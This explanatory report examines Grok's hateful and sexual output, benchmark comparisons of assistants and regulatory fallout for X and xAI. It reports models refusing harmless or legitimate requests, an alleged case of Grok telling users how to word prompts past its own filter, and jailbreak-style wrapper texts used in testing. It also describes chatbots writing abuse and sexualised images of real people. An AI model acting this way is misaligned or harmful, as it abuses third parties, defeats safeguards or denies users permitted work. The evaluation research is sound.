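The users who asked Grok for insults in March 2026 could have used Gab's chatbots or downloaded an uncensored model. Instead, they asked the assistant on the network where they already spent their time and where their friends and rivals would see the answer. A Manchester United supporter who wants to insult Liverpool fans, for example, needs them to read the insult. Demand for a separate hostile assistant looks small, but many people may ask for abuse from a mainstream product that provides it alongside its other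 uses.

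## How assistants compare when asked for hateful text

X users' requests to Grok for insults in March 2026 don't show whether other assistants would have refused. Testing that requires giving several assistants the same hostile requests. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which had briefly checked Grok during the Hitler posts, published the best-known comparison of this kind on 28 January 2026.

### The ADL index

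Researchers held more than 25,000 conversations with six assistants between August and October 2025, according to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). The 37 topics covered "anti-Jewish" claims such as Holocaust denial, "anti-Zionist" claims, and extremist narratives from across the political spectrum. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. They tried to behave as ordinary users would, and did not set out to defeat the safeguards.

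Of the six assistants the ADL scored, Anthropic's Claude ranked highest with 80 out of 100 and Grok lowest with 21, but the ADL found gaps in all six. When asked for a YouTube script, some models wrote a character who blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every major economic collapse. The ADL did not name those models.

Grok's overall score of 21 out of 100 combines very uneven results. The ADL tested five kinds of request in each of three subject areas, making fifteen tests. Grok did almost perfectly on survey questions about Jews and Zionism but scored zero on five other tests, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’*. If the ADL weighted all fifteen tests equally, those two survey results supplied about 13 of Grok's 21 points, and Grok averaged about 9 out of 100 on the other thirteen tests. Punto Informatico's *Grok è il chatbot più antisemita*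 reported that Grok was particularly weak in longer conversations and on images.

All six models tended to do best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, so Grok had an extreme form of a common fault. This is another reason to be wary of questionnaires like the one Rozado gave the early Grok. For ADL's *Generating Hate* (2025), researchers had asked four models to rate their agreement with statements about Jews and Israel, 8,600 times each. Grok 4 would probably have looked like one of the safest assistants on a similar test.

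### How testers arrive at a score

To produce a score like the ADL's, testers choose a set of hostile claims and turn each one into several requests. They send each request more than once because a model's answers vary. People or another AI model sort the answers into categories, and the testers assign points to each category and average the scores. If the ADL spread its conversations evenly, it had about 22 for each combination of model, topic and kind of request, which is enough to detect a large difference on one topic but not a small one.

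How assistants rank can depend on the categories a test uses. The ADL judged whether a model could "detect and educate against" harmful or false theories, so an accurate but uncritical account of a theory scores badly. Its list of failures includes summaries that gave the arguments for a hateful theory without any counterargument or sign that the theory was harmful.

Suppose that testers ask two imaginary assistants 100 times each to explain a conspiracy theory about a minority:

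| | Rebuts it | Explains it neutrally | Endorses it | Score if neutral answers pass | Score if neutral answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 50 |
| Assistant B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 60 |

Assistant B endorses the theory six times as often as Assistant A, but it scores better than Assistant A if neutral explanations count as failures. Either scoring rule can be justified, because a teacher preparing a lesson on a racist pamphlet needs an accurate summary of it, while a teenager who has just come across the pamphlet may need to hear what is wrong with it.

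The ADL's single total for each assistant mixes different faults. Testers can avoid this by reporting each category separately. The *AI False Claims Monitor* from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, records whether an assistant refutes a false claim, repeats it or gives no real answer. The ADL wrote that Grok's five zeros reflected answers that "validated rather than countered" biased narratives, so neutral summaries cannot account for all of its poor result. But Grok's total of 21 does not show how often it endorsed a claim and how often it merely failed to object.

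### Tests covering other groups

Two academic studies from 2026 covered much more than antisemitism. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used nine models, not including Grok, to repeat an earlier experiment. They wrote three hostile and three harmless requests about each of 34 groups defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexual orientation or disability. They sent each request on its own and inside each of two texts designed to get round a model's refusals. They sent each version three times, which produced 1,836 answers per model.

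Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI, wrote hateful text in 1,253 of its answers, the most of any model. GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, wrote none. GPT-4 had written 312 hateful answers in the earlier experiment, and Becker and colleagues think OpenAI has since blocked both evasive texts. Religious groups attracted the highest share of hateful answers, and groups defined by disability or sexuality the lowest.

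Most of the hateful answers came from requests with the evasive text. Those requests got hateful answers 39% of the time, compared with about 13% for the plain requests. Half the requests in each set were harmless, which lowers both percentages.

GPT-5-nano had a clean record, but it refused 1,521 requests. Only 918 of the requests sent were hostile, so it refused at least 603 harmless ones. It answered 315 requests, close to the 306 harmless ones that the researchers sent plainly. It therefore probably answered those and refused nearly everything wrapped in text meant to defeat its safeguards. Ordinary users would seldom notice this, since few people wrap harmless questions in such text.

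Becker and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, label the answers, then checked 900 of its labels by hand. The model agreed with the human label 87.6% of the time, and its most common mistake was to call harmless text hateful. Its accuracy also varied by group. On the earlier experiment's answers, it scored 0.96 for text about Christians but 0.75 for text about Asian people, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. An automatic judge can therefore make one group look better protected than another even when the assistants treated them alike.

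The other study, *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), included Grok. Kim, Son and colleagues wrote 80 requests for a joke that a member of one group might tell about another. They filled in the groups from a list of 33 identities, then swapped the teller and the target. They sent 48,400 of the resulting requests, and another 13,200 that named only a target, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. The Grok version dates from 9 July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts.

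One study measured how much a model's refusal rate changed when the groups in a request swapped places. Claude refused jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse (a difference of 54 requests out of 80). For Grok, the difference was three requests. In eight of the ten categories, including religion, sex and sexual orientation, Grok's widest gap was below 7 points.

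Race was the main exception. Grok refused jokes by a white person about a black person 25 percentage points more often than the reverse, a wider gap than Claude's 16. Grok must therefore have refused at least 20 of those 80 requests, so it kept some limit on racist jokes even though its maker advertised it as refusing less.

These gaps measure unequal treatment, and they are a poor guide to how much abuse a model writes. A model that refused every joke and one that refused none would both have a gap of zero. Kim and colleagues treat any gap as a kind of unfairness, but many people think it worse for a rich man to mock the poor than for a poor man to mock the rich, and would regard some of the difference as good judgment.

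### Refusing too much

Other testers look for the opposite fault, refusing legitimate requests. SpeechMap, an open research project, asks models to help write controversial speech, such as criticism of governments, satire and unpopular moral arguments. It classifies each answer as complete, evasive or refused. Its founders fear that AI models that won't discuss a subject will narrow what people can say about it in public.

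In April 2025 Grok 3 complied with 96.2% of the project's requests, compared with an average of 71.3% for all models, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. Grok 4.20 complied with 98.2% when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't. The lower figure reduced xAI's average enough that Mistral AI replaced it as the most permissive company, SpeechMap reported. Anthropic's models averaged 39.3%.

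SpeechMap's explanation for the gap of more than 35 points between two settings of one release is that training a model to reason can change its other behavior if the developer doesn't watch for it. xAI may instead have adjusted how readily the model answered in the reasoning setting alone. Either way, the gap suggests that xAI had not closely controlled how often the model refused.

Some of the refusals that lower a model's SpeechMap score are reasonable. In the spring of 2025, 10.5% of models agreed to argue for outlawing Judaism and 16.1% for outlawing Hinduism, with a higher figure for Islam, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. Treating the religions differently is inconsistent, but a company can reasonably choose not to have its assistant campaign for a ban on any of them.

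The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions on removing posts, asked ten commercial models for material such as flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders around the world (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so foreign censors had no direct control over the sender or the servers.

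A chart in Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Opinion Prompts Only* (2026) shows that the models were no more reluctant to answer opinion questions about restrictive countries than about permissive ones. They were more cautious when asked to write something to hand out, such as a flyer, and are most likely to refuse in the places where a dissident would have most use for it. The Oversight Board warned that products built on these models might unintentionally spread the restrictions of governments that suppress criticism.

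### Do the assistants that refuse least write the most abuse?

The ADL's results line up well with those of a study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that promotes free expression. Its researchers sent eight models more than 500 prompts on contested political and social issues, reviewed the companies' published rules, and ranked the models by openness. Five of the model versions also appear in the ADL's index. Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* lists all of the index's scores.

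| Model | ADL score out of 100 | Place for openness among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 4 |
| Llama 4 | 31 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 21 | 1 |

DeepSeek's R1, the sixth assistant in the ADL's index, scored 50. The think tank tested a different DeepSeek model, V3.1, and ranked it as one of the two most restrictive.

Grok refuses little and handles hatred badly, but the other four models don't fit that pattern. Among those four, the two most open models also scored highest on the ADL's test, and the least open, Llama 4, scored lowest. GPT-5 came second in both rankings, which suggests that a developer can let a model argue about contested subjects and still train it to answer an antisemitic claim properly. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an open model doesn't have to score low on the ADL's test.

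On balance, the evidence on Mistral AI supports the suspicion. The company leads SpeechMap's table for compliance, and one of its models wrote the most hateful answers in Becker and colleagues' experiment. But that model is old and much smaller than the company's main products, and The Future of Free Speech placed the newer Mistral Medium 3.1 only sixth.

The tests themselves also create some of the connection. If a user asks for an essay in favour of banning a religion and the assistant writes it, SpeechMap records a success, while a tester looking for hostile content would probably record a failure. A model that writes whatever users ask for will rank near the top of one kind of table and near the bottom of the other, whatever its character. These results therefore reflect an assistant's obedience at least as clearly as its hostility. Betley's experiments with GPT-4o showed that excessive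 obedience and hostility can occur separately.

### Old versions

Developers replace models faster than researchers can test them. The ADL published its scores three months after it finished testing, and warned that they captured "a moment in time". By November 2026 the leading models included Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. No comparative test of hateful output appears to cover either model or Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7. The ADL gave its score of 21 to a Grok model that xAI has since replaced several times, so the score does not measure today's Grok.

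The ADL tested Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini again in March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran. It asked each one eight questions in English and Persian and collected 800 answers, as The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reported. All four rejected antisemitic conspiracy theories less firmly in Persian. Grok supported some of its answers with posts by X users, including one who ran a Star Trek fan account and another who seemed to be impersonating Iran's Supreme Leader.

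The study mainly compared languages, so it doesn't update the 2025 ranking. The models' weaker command of Persian may also explain part of the difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI works best in English, by a wider margin than global benchmarks suggest.

The Washington Post tested the political lean of more recent models. Grok and Gab's Arya gave left-leaning answers more often than not, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, although Torba sells Arya as reliably right-wing. But a model's position on taxes or immigration is weak evidence of whether it will write abuse.

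### Who decides what counts

The ADL defines antisemitism broadly enough to include some hostility to Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state. Gizmodo, which was scathing about Grok, pointed out that antisemitic and anti-Zionist rhetoric are different things. The Persian study shows how hard they can be to separate. One of its questions was whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war with Iran. The idea draws on an old accusation that Jews manipulate other countries into fighting for them. But someone opposed to the war might ask the question in good faith, and an assistant could lose marks for taking it seriously.

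The ADL also has a mixed history with Musk. He accused the group of trying to "kill" Twitter, now X, by encouraging advertisers to leave. But its chief executive once praised him as "the Henry Ford of our time", and the group defended him in 2025 after he made a gesture that many people took for a Nazi salute. This history does not suggest a simple vendetta, and Grok's near-perfect marks on the ADL's survey questions are hard to reconcile with a test designed to make it fail.

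The groups that measure refusals have commitments too. SpeechMap asks for donations by arguing that AI refusals matter for freedom of speech. It now uses Grok 4.1 Fast to judge the answers, so a model from one of the companies in its table helps determine the results. SpeechMap says it switched for cost and accuracy, and the new judge is 93% cheaper.

SpeechMap published the effects of changing its judge, which were mostly small. Different judges disagree on about a fifth of individual answers, but the share of answers counted as complete across all models moved by less than 0.2 points. Anthropic's average fell from 42.9 to 39.3, the largest change for any company. SpeechMap calls the shifts minor. It publishes all its data and has kept the old judgments, so readers can check this.

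A broader objection is that most of these studies rely on single requests, which are easy to repeat and score. The ADL also tested conversations of several steps, which were among Grok's weak points, so single-request tests probably make it look better than it is. Even the ADL's conversations involved only one user, but in July 2025 Grok wrote its worst posts in public threads full of other people's abuse. Common Sense Media later found that the @grok account had looser limits than the app.

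All these tests begin with a hostile claim, a contested subject or a request for a joke, so they mostly measure requested hostility. To measure unrequested hostility, which none of them does, testers would have to ask ordinary questions, such as who the woman in a photograph is, in threads where other users are already posting abuse, and count the abusive answers. They would need thousands of questions because such answers are rare.

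## What the episodes cost the company and what it gained

By early December 2026, seventeen months after Grok praised Hitler, no European, British or American regulator had announced a fine against xAI or X over Grok's text or images. The European Commission did fine X €120 million in that time, but for faults unrelated to Grok. Most of the official cases about Grok were still open, at very different stages.

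| Authority | First step | Latest step | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish court | Order of 9 July 2025 | Same order | A block on about 50 posts |
| European Commission, on Grok | Questions to X in September 2025 | Formal proceedings since 26 January 2026 | Suspicion; no decision |
| European Commission, on X's design, advertising and data | Proceedings from December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025, now before a court | Finding and penalty, unrelated to Grok |
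| Paris prosecutor | Inquiry opened in January 2025 | Investigating judges in charge since May 2026 | Suspicion; no trial |
| Ofcom | Formal investigation from 12 January 2026 | Weighing its evidence since October | Suspicion; no provisional finding |
| New York City Council | Subpoena in September 2026 | Company testified on 16 October | Public criticism |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits of 23 November 2026 | Same lawsuits | Allegations |

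### Europe

Turkey and Poland reacted first. The day after Grok abused President Erdoğan, a Turkish order restricted part of Grok but left the rest available, despite headlines about a ban. The same day, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission for abusing Polish politicians. xAI had already switched off Grok's text replies the evening before, so neither government's action caused that.

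The European Commission was slow to act. It asked X about the antisemitic posts in September 2025, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, and opened formal proceedings four months later, after the surge in sexualised images. It is acting under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

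According to the Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X*, the Commission is investigating whether X assessed the dangers of adding Grok, and whether it submitted a risk assessment beforehand, as the Act requires when a new feature significantly changes a platform's risks. It is also examining X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. The Commission can end the investigation by finding X in breach or by accepting promises from the company.

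X's greatest legal exposure may be in its risk reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, it can establish that breach without tracing the harm done by any particular image. Her article is a commentary ahead of a longer study, and X may well dispute her reading of the law.

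The fine that X did receive shows how long such cases take. The Commission spent two years investigating X's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to its data. In July 2026, seven months after the fine, it accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X* (2026). X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge, and Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reported its view that the Commission was overreaching. It is unclear whether X has paid.

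Prosecutors in Paris are investigating some of Grok's output as possible crimes. Their inquiry began with a lawmaker's complaint about X's algorithms, and they later widened it to cover the sexualised images and Grok's French post about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Police searched X's French offices in February 2026, and in April Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, ignored a summons to voluntary interviews.

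In early May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges. The Straits Times' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* reported that the prosecutor had asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three of the companies under formal investigation, a step that comes well before any trial. The judges had apparently not done so by late August. Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) described a forthcoming book in which the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for that step. Musk had dismissed the original accusations in 2025 as politically motivated.

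### Britain

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, within days of the January images. It gave X until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from X, or to have X blocked in Britain.

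The Act may not cover every use of Grok. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), the law treats AI-generated material that users share on a social network like anything else they post. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time may fall outside the Act, unless it searches several websites or can produce pornography. Ofcom therefore investigated X but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app and website.

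On 14 October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it believes X did, it must send the company a provisional view and let it reply before making a final decision, so a penalty for the January images is unlikely before 2027. Ofcom also dropped the question of age checks, because X had closed a gap, found by investigators, that let some accounts see pornography without proving their age. The questions about illegal content and users' complaints remain.

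### The United States

The New York City Council used publicity rather than any power to punish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath at its hearing on AI safety on 5 October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI*). Musk's company, SpaceXAI, stayed away despite a subpoena. Its representative, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, appeared by video on 16 October, after the Council threatened to go to court.

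Julie Menin, the Council's Speaker, told the hearing that she had seen Grok generate sexualised images with her face within seconds, and that the tool offered to make them more sexual. According to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX*, she called the company's testimony not credible. Castillo Madrid repeated that the company prohibits such images and offered to have its safety team look into Menin's case, but she could not say how many people worked on safety or name the outside evaluators. Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing over his dismissal, testified that in his time xAI had about 200 technical staff working directly on its models and three on safety.

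The lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon could cost much more. Both states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the company of misleading people about safety. Virginia wants a court order, repayment to consumers, the surrender of profits and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, with up to $1,000 more for investigative costs, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Virginia recorded 986,624 downloads of the Grok app from internet addresses in the state between January 2025 and September 2026. If each download counted as a violation, the penalties would come to nearly $2.5 billion. A court would more likely arrive at a far smaller number, and the states have to win first.

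Some of Virginia's allegations go beyond the January images. The state says xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the last four months of 2025, and that police could initially use fewer than a tenth of them because basic user data was missing. It also says its investigators got sexualised pictures of real people from Grok shortly before filing, and that when Grok blocked one request, it explained which words had triggered the filter and wrote alternatives that worked. Documents and test records can settle both claims, so a trial may test them better than the general charge that the company put growth before safety.

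Before suing, Virginia offered the company a settlement called an assurance of voluntary compliance, but the company declined to sign. In *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable*, Duncan (2026) quotes Rayfield's charge that the company regarded the missing safeguards as "a feature, not a bug". Torba used almost the same words to advertise Gab's chatbot.

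### Government customers

While these cases built up, the American government became one of Grok's customers. On 14 July 2025, six days after the Hitler posts, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though it may spend much less. Officials had presumably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared, but they went ahead with the announcement two days after xAI apologized.

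xAI did lose one deal, for a while. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, was preparing that summer to offer several companies' assistants to its agencies. WIRED reported in August that it had dropped xAI from the announcement, and that some of its employees blamed Grok's antisemitic posts. Neither side confirmed the reason. If the employees were right, this was the clearest commercial penalty for the July episode, and it lasted about seven weeks. On 25 September the agency announced that federal departments could have Grok for 42 cents each for eighteen months.

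xAI earns almost nothing at that price. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their assistants for a dollar, and Google for 47 cents, so all four companies were giving up revenue for the chance to become established in government offices. The deal also gave xAI an official endorsement soon after a scandal.

The military went further during the next episode. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's collection of AI tools for its staff, and would run on its classified networks. xAI agreed to terms for classified use the following month. A version for soldiers and analysts doesn't have to use the same prompts or modes as the @grok account, so the Pentagon could reasonably judge it separately. Still, xAI had kept its most prestigious customer through two scandals in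 six months.

### Users, subscribers and investors

The evidence on ordinary customers is thin, and much of it comes from parties to the dispute. The best independent figures for July 2025 are estimates by Appfigures, a company that tracks app sales. Grok 4 launched the day after the Hitler posts, and TechCrunch used the estimates to report that daily revenue from Grok's iPhone app roughly quadrupled in the next two days. The companions launched within a week of Grok 4 and raised downloads by about 40%, but revenue by only about 9%.

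The new model therefore seems to have earned more that month than the flirtatious characters did, although people who downloaded the app for a companion may have subscribed later. The figures show no sign that the Hitler posts drove paying users away, but the major launch could have hidden some losses.

The closest available sales figure for the January images comes from Virginia, which alleges that X's revenue from mobile in-app purchases rose 18% in a single day when X restricted image editing to subscribers. If that is accurate, some people paid for image editing or for something else that came with it. But Virginia is trying to prove that the company profited, and one day's increase is weak evidence of revenue for the whole month. Some subscribers may have cancelled six days later, when X stopped the edits for everyone.

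Virginia's count of nearly a million downloads is more reliable, though it covers 21 months and doesn't show whether people came for the companions, the images or the new models. It could also include downloads from elsewhere, because the state hosts many data centres and traffic from other places may be routed through them. Vergnolle cites 83.5 million monthly users worldwide at the end of 2025, but her source is a marketing firm's blog, so the figure is only a rough guess.

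On 6 January 2026, when Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought. The investors must have negotiated most of the deal before the surge in these images, so the funding was not a reward for it. But the outcry did not stop xAI from announcing the deal, and SpaceX bought the company the next month.

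In March, French prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that someone might have "deliberately orchestrated" the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. Musk did encourage the trend by posting his own bikini picture. But prosecutors have published no evidence that he foresaw the outcry and expected it to make the companies more valuable, which they would need to show a scheme. The rise in use that came with the images would also have given a company enough reason to let them continue.

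SpaceX's share prospectus of May 2026 described the legal and commercial risks of the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as possibilities, but several had already happened. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, had sued xAI in January over sexual images of her, regulators had opened cases, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. The company kept the modes anyway, which suggests it expected them to be worth the trouble. It has published no figures for what they earn.

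### Which changes followed which pressure

The order of events is the best available guide to what moved the company.

| When | Pressure at the time | What the company changed | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Public outcry; no official action yet | Stopped text replies and deleted the "politically incorrect" line | Everywhere, but the line was back within about a week |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | Public outcry and Ofcom's deadline of 9 January | Limited image requests on X to subscribers | Everywhere, on X only |
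| 14 January 2026 | Blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia; Ofcom's formal investigation | Stopped edits of real people into revealing clothing | Everywhere on X; a further block on generating such images only where they are illegal |
| May 2026 | Months of talks with Ofcom | Promised to review reported hate and terror content faster | Britain |
| By October 2026 | Ofcom's investigation and further talks | Blocked pornographic images and explicit chats with companions in the Grok app, and fixed age checks on X | Britain |

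None of these changes followed a fine over Grok. In July 2025 the company acted on public embarrassment alone, within hours of noticing the posts. In January 2026 it faced public anger and official pressure at the same time, and the public record doesn't show which led to the changes. X introduced its first limit at the very end of the period Ofcom had given it, and its second four days after countries began cutting off Grok. The European Commission opened its proceedings twelve days after the second limit, so they could have influenced the company only if it expected them.

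A regulator's threat of a fine can change what a company does even if no fine follows, and Ofcom is the strongest example. It got restrictions on the Grok app, which it had said it could not investigate. A company that faces a possible fine of a tenth of its revenue has good reason to cooperate with a regulator's requests, even while it disputes other matters.

Ofcom's responsibilities limited what it obtained. The age checks protect British children from seeing pornography, but they don't stop users in other countries from altering women's photographs. In May, X promised to review suspected hate and terror content reported through its British tool within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. X's first quarterly report showed that it had met those targets, but Ofcom remains worried about how effectively X removes illegal material.

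Even a quick review of complaints would come after Grok had posted its replies publicly. If a rule requiring quick review had applied on 8 July 2025, users could still have kept asking for violent posts about Will Stancil until someone at X had read the first complaints.

The consequences also came too late to affect the products xAI launched in the meantime. The company released its companions and the "Spicy" image setting within weeks of the Hitler posts, which by then had done it little harm beyond embarrassment and perhaps the delayed federal deal. The Commission first asked about those posts in September. The two American states sued over the images ten months after X introduced its main restrictions, and their investigators could still get around the limits.

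The sums were small for a company of this size. The €120 million fine (about $137 million) was less than 1% of the $20 billion that xAI raised in January, and it was not for these episodes. Larger penalties, such as 10% of revenue in Britain, are so far only possibilities. They may still matter in 2027, and the company's lawyers evidently took the risk seriously enough to describe it to investors. But until the end of 2026, interruptions to Grok's business were short, and the company imposed most of them itself.

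### Who would receive the money

Hardly any of this money would reach the targets of Grok's abusive output. Fines under the British and European laws go into public funds. Virginia's civil penalties would go to the state, and the repayments it seeks are for consumers who used X or Grok and believed the company's promises. A woman whose picture a stranger altered might qualify, but only if she had an account, and the repayment would be for being misled as a customer, not for the image.

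People who want compensation have to sue for it themselves. The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX* reported more than a dozen lawsuits by people who say that Grok made sexual images of them, some as children. Jess Asato's claim in Britain is among the furthest along of those made public, and the company denies it. None of these cases is known to have ended in a payment.

SpaceX has itself sued users accused of making child sexual abuse material. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) described one of these lawsuits in July. The suits may deter others, and a user who deliberately made such material deserves to be held responsible. But any damages would go to SpaceX, because it is the plaintiff.

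People who suffered written abuse can hope for even less. The Hillsborough families saw the posts deleted and were promised an investigation by X's engineers. In Bern, a criminal inquiry into the insult against Karin Keller-Sutter could lead to punishment for whoever asked for it, if the police can identify them.

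## Whether competition lowers content floors

Most of the people Grok abused were not paying customers, and hardly any of them can expect compensation, so their losses barely affect the company's finances. A company that lowers its content floor may win users from stricter rivals, which may then lower their own floors to win the users back. People outside the conversation, who had no say in this, could face more abuse from every assistant.

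The argument fails if any of its steps is wrong. If few customers want a lower floor, rivals have no reason to lower theirs. If rivals respond by letting their assistants swear or discuss politics more freely, third parties are no worse off. A company may also loosen its rules for reasons unrelated to competitors, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

### When a lower floor pays

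A company gains by lowering its floor when:

*profit from users won > profit from customers lost + expected penalties*

Lost customers include individuals, businesses and advertisers. The expected penalty is the size of a fine or court award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The formula leaves out harm to third parties, which affects the company only if the victims are customers who might leave, or if a court or regulator makes the company pay.

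The rival's decision matters too. In an invented example, two companies each have 10 million customers and make $10 a year in profit from each one, so each company earns $100 million. At each company, 2 million customers would move to whichever assistant had the lower floor, and another 1 million, such as schools and worried parents, would move to the stricter one. The rest don't care. If both companies lower their floors, the cautious customers have nowhere stricter to go, and half of them give up assistants.

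A company that lowers its content floor alone gains 2 million customers and loses 1 million, so its profit rises to $110 million. Its rival's profit falls to $90 million. If the rival follows, it gets back the customers who left but loses half a million cautious ones, which leaves it with $95 million, so it follows. Both companies now earn less than at the start, but neither can go back alone without its profit dropping to $90 million.

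The result changes if each company has 1.6 million cautious customers. A company that loosens its filters alone earns $104 million and its rival $96 million. If the rival followed, it would earn $92 million, so it stays strict and the market splits. The companies in the example are identical, so either could be the one to loosen its filters. In practice it would probably be the one with the fewest cautious customers to lose, such as a newcomer.

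A penalty can keep both companies strict even in the original case. If a company that lowers its floor has a one-in-ten chance of a $120 million fine, its expected penalty is $12 million. A company that lowered its floor alone would then expect to earn $98 million, less than it earns by staying strict.

| Invented case | Neither lowers its floor | One lowers it | Both lower it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
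| 1 million cautious customers each, no penalty | $100m each | $110m for that company, $90m for its rival | $95m each | Both lower it |
| 1.6 million cautious customers each, no penalty | $100m each | $104m and $96m | $92m each | One lowers it |
| 1 million cautious customers each, expected penalty of $12m | $100m each | $98m and $90m | $83m each | Neither lowers it |

If the penalty were half as large, one company would become permissive and its rival would stay strict. The first could still make $104 million by being the only permissive company, but a rival that followed would earn $89 million, less than the $90 million it would earn by staying strict. A regulator that sets fines too low may therefore end up with one permissive company and wrongly conclude that its fines had no effect.

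Suppose also that each company that lowers its floor does $30 million of harm to third parties. In the first case the total harm is $60 million, but it doesn't affect either company's decision because neither pays for it. If the law made each company pay for the harm it caused, neither would lower its floor, since the most it could gain is $10 million.

The example assumes that customers know how strict each company is, but they may not. *Essays on the Economics of Controversial Policies* (Jiménez Durán, 2022) reports a survey that asked 3,000 American Twitter users how often the network acted against hateful posts. The median guess was 36%, while Jiménez Durán's own estimate was between 3.6% and 9.1%, depending on how he defined hateful. If people misjudge a network they use regularly by that much, an assistant's cautious customers may not notice a lower floor until there is a scandal.

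### What research on social networks adds

Social networks decide what to delete, much as AI companies decide what to refuse. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model the deletion decision of a network with no competitors. Each user has a position *x* between 0 and 1 that measures how extreme their posts are. Users get a benefit of *αx* from posting, so extreme users enjoy it most. They also get a benefit *v* from reading, which is reduced by posts more extreme than their own. The network deletes everything above a cut-off it chooses, and people join if they expect to benefit overall.

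A network funded by advertising wants as many users as possible. It deletes extreme posts only if *α* is below √(2*v*), that is, if posting matters little enough compared with reading. Its best cut-off is then √(2*v*). A network that charges a subscription deletes posts in fewer circumstances, but when it does, it uses a stricter cut-off of √(2*v*/3). If *v* is 0.25, the advertising network deletes everything above about 0.71 and the subscription network everything above about 0.41.

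The difference comes from the fee, which drives away mild users first because they get less out of posting. The extreme users who remain are less bothered by one another, so deleting posts attracts few new customers. But if the network decides to attract mild users, it can lower the fee and delete more at the same time. Liu and colleagues also examined 103 real networks and found only two that did no moderation, both funded mainly by subscriptions. They describe this evidence as consistent with their theory but not conclusive.

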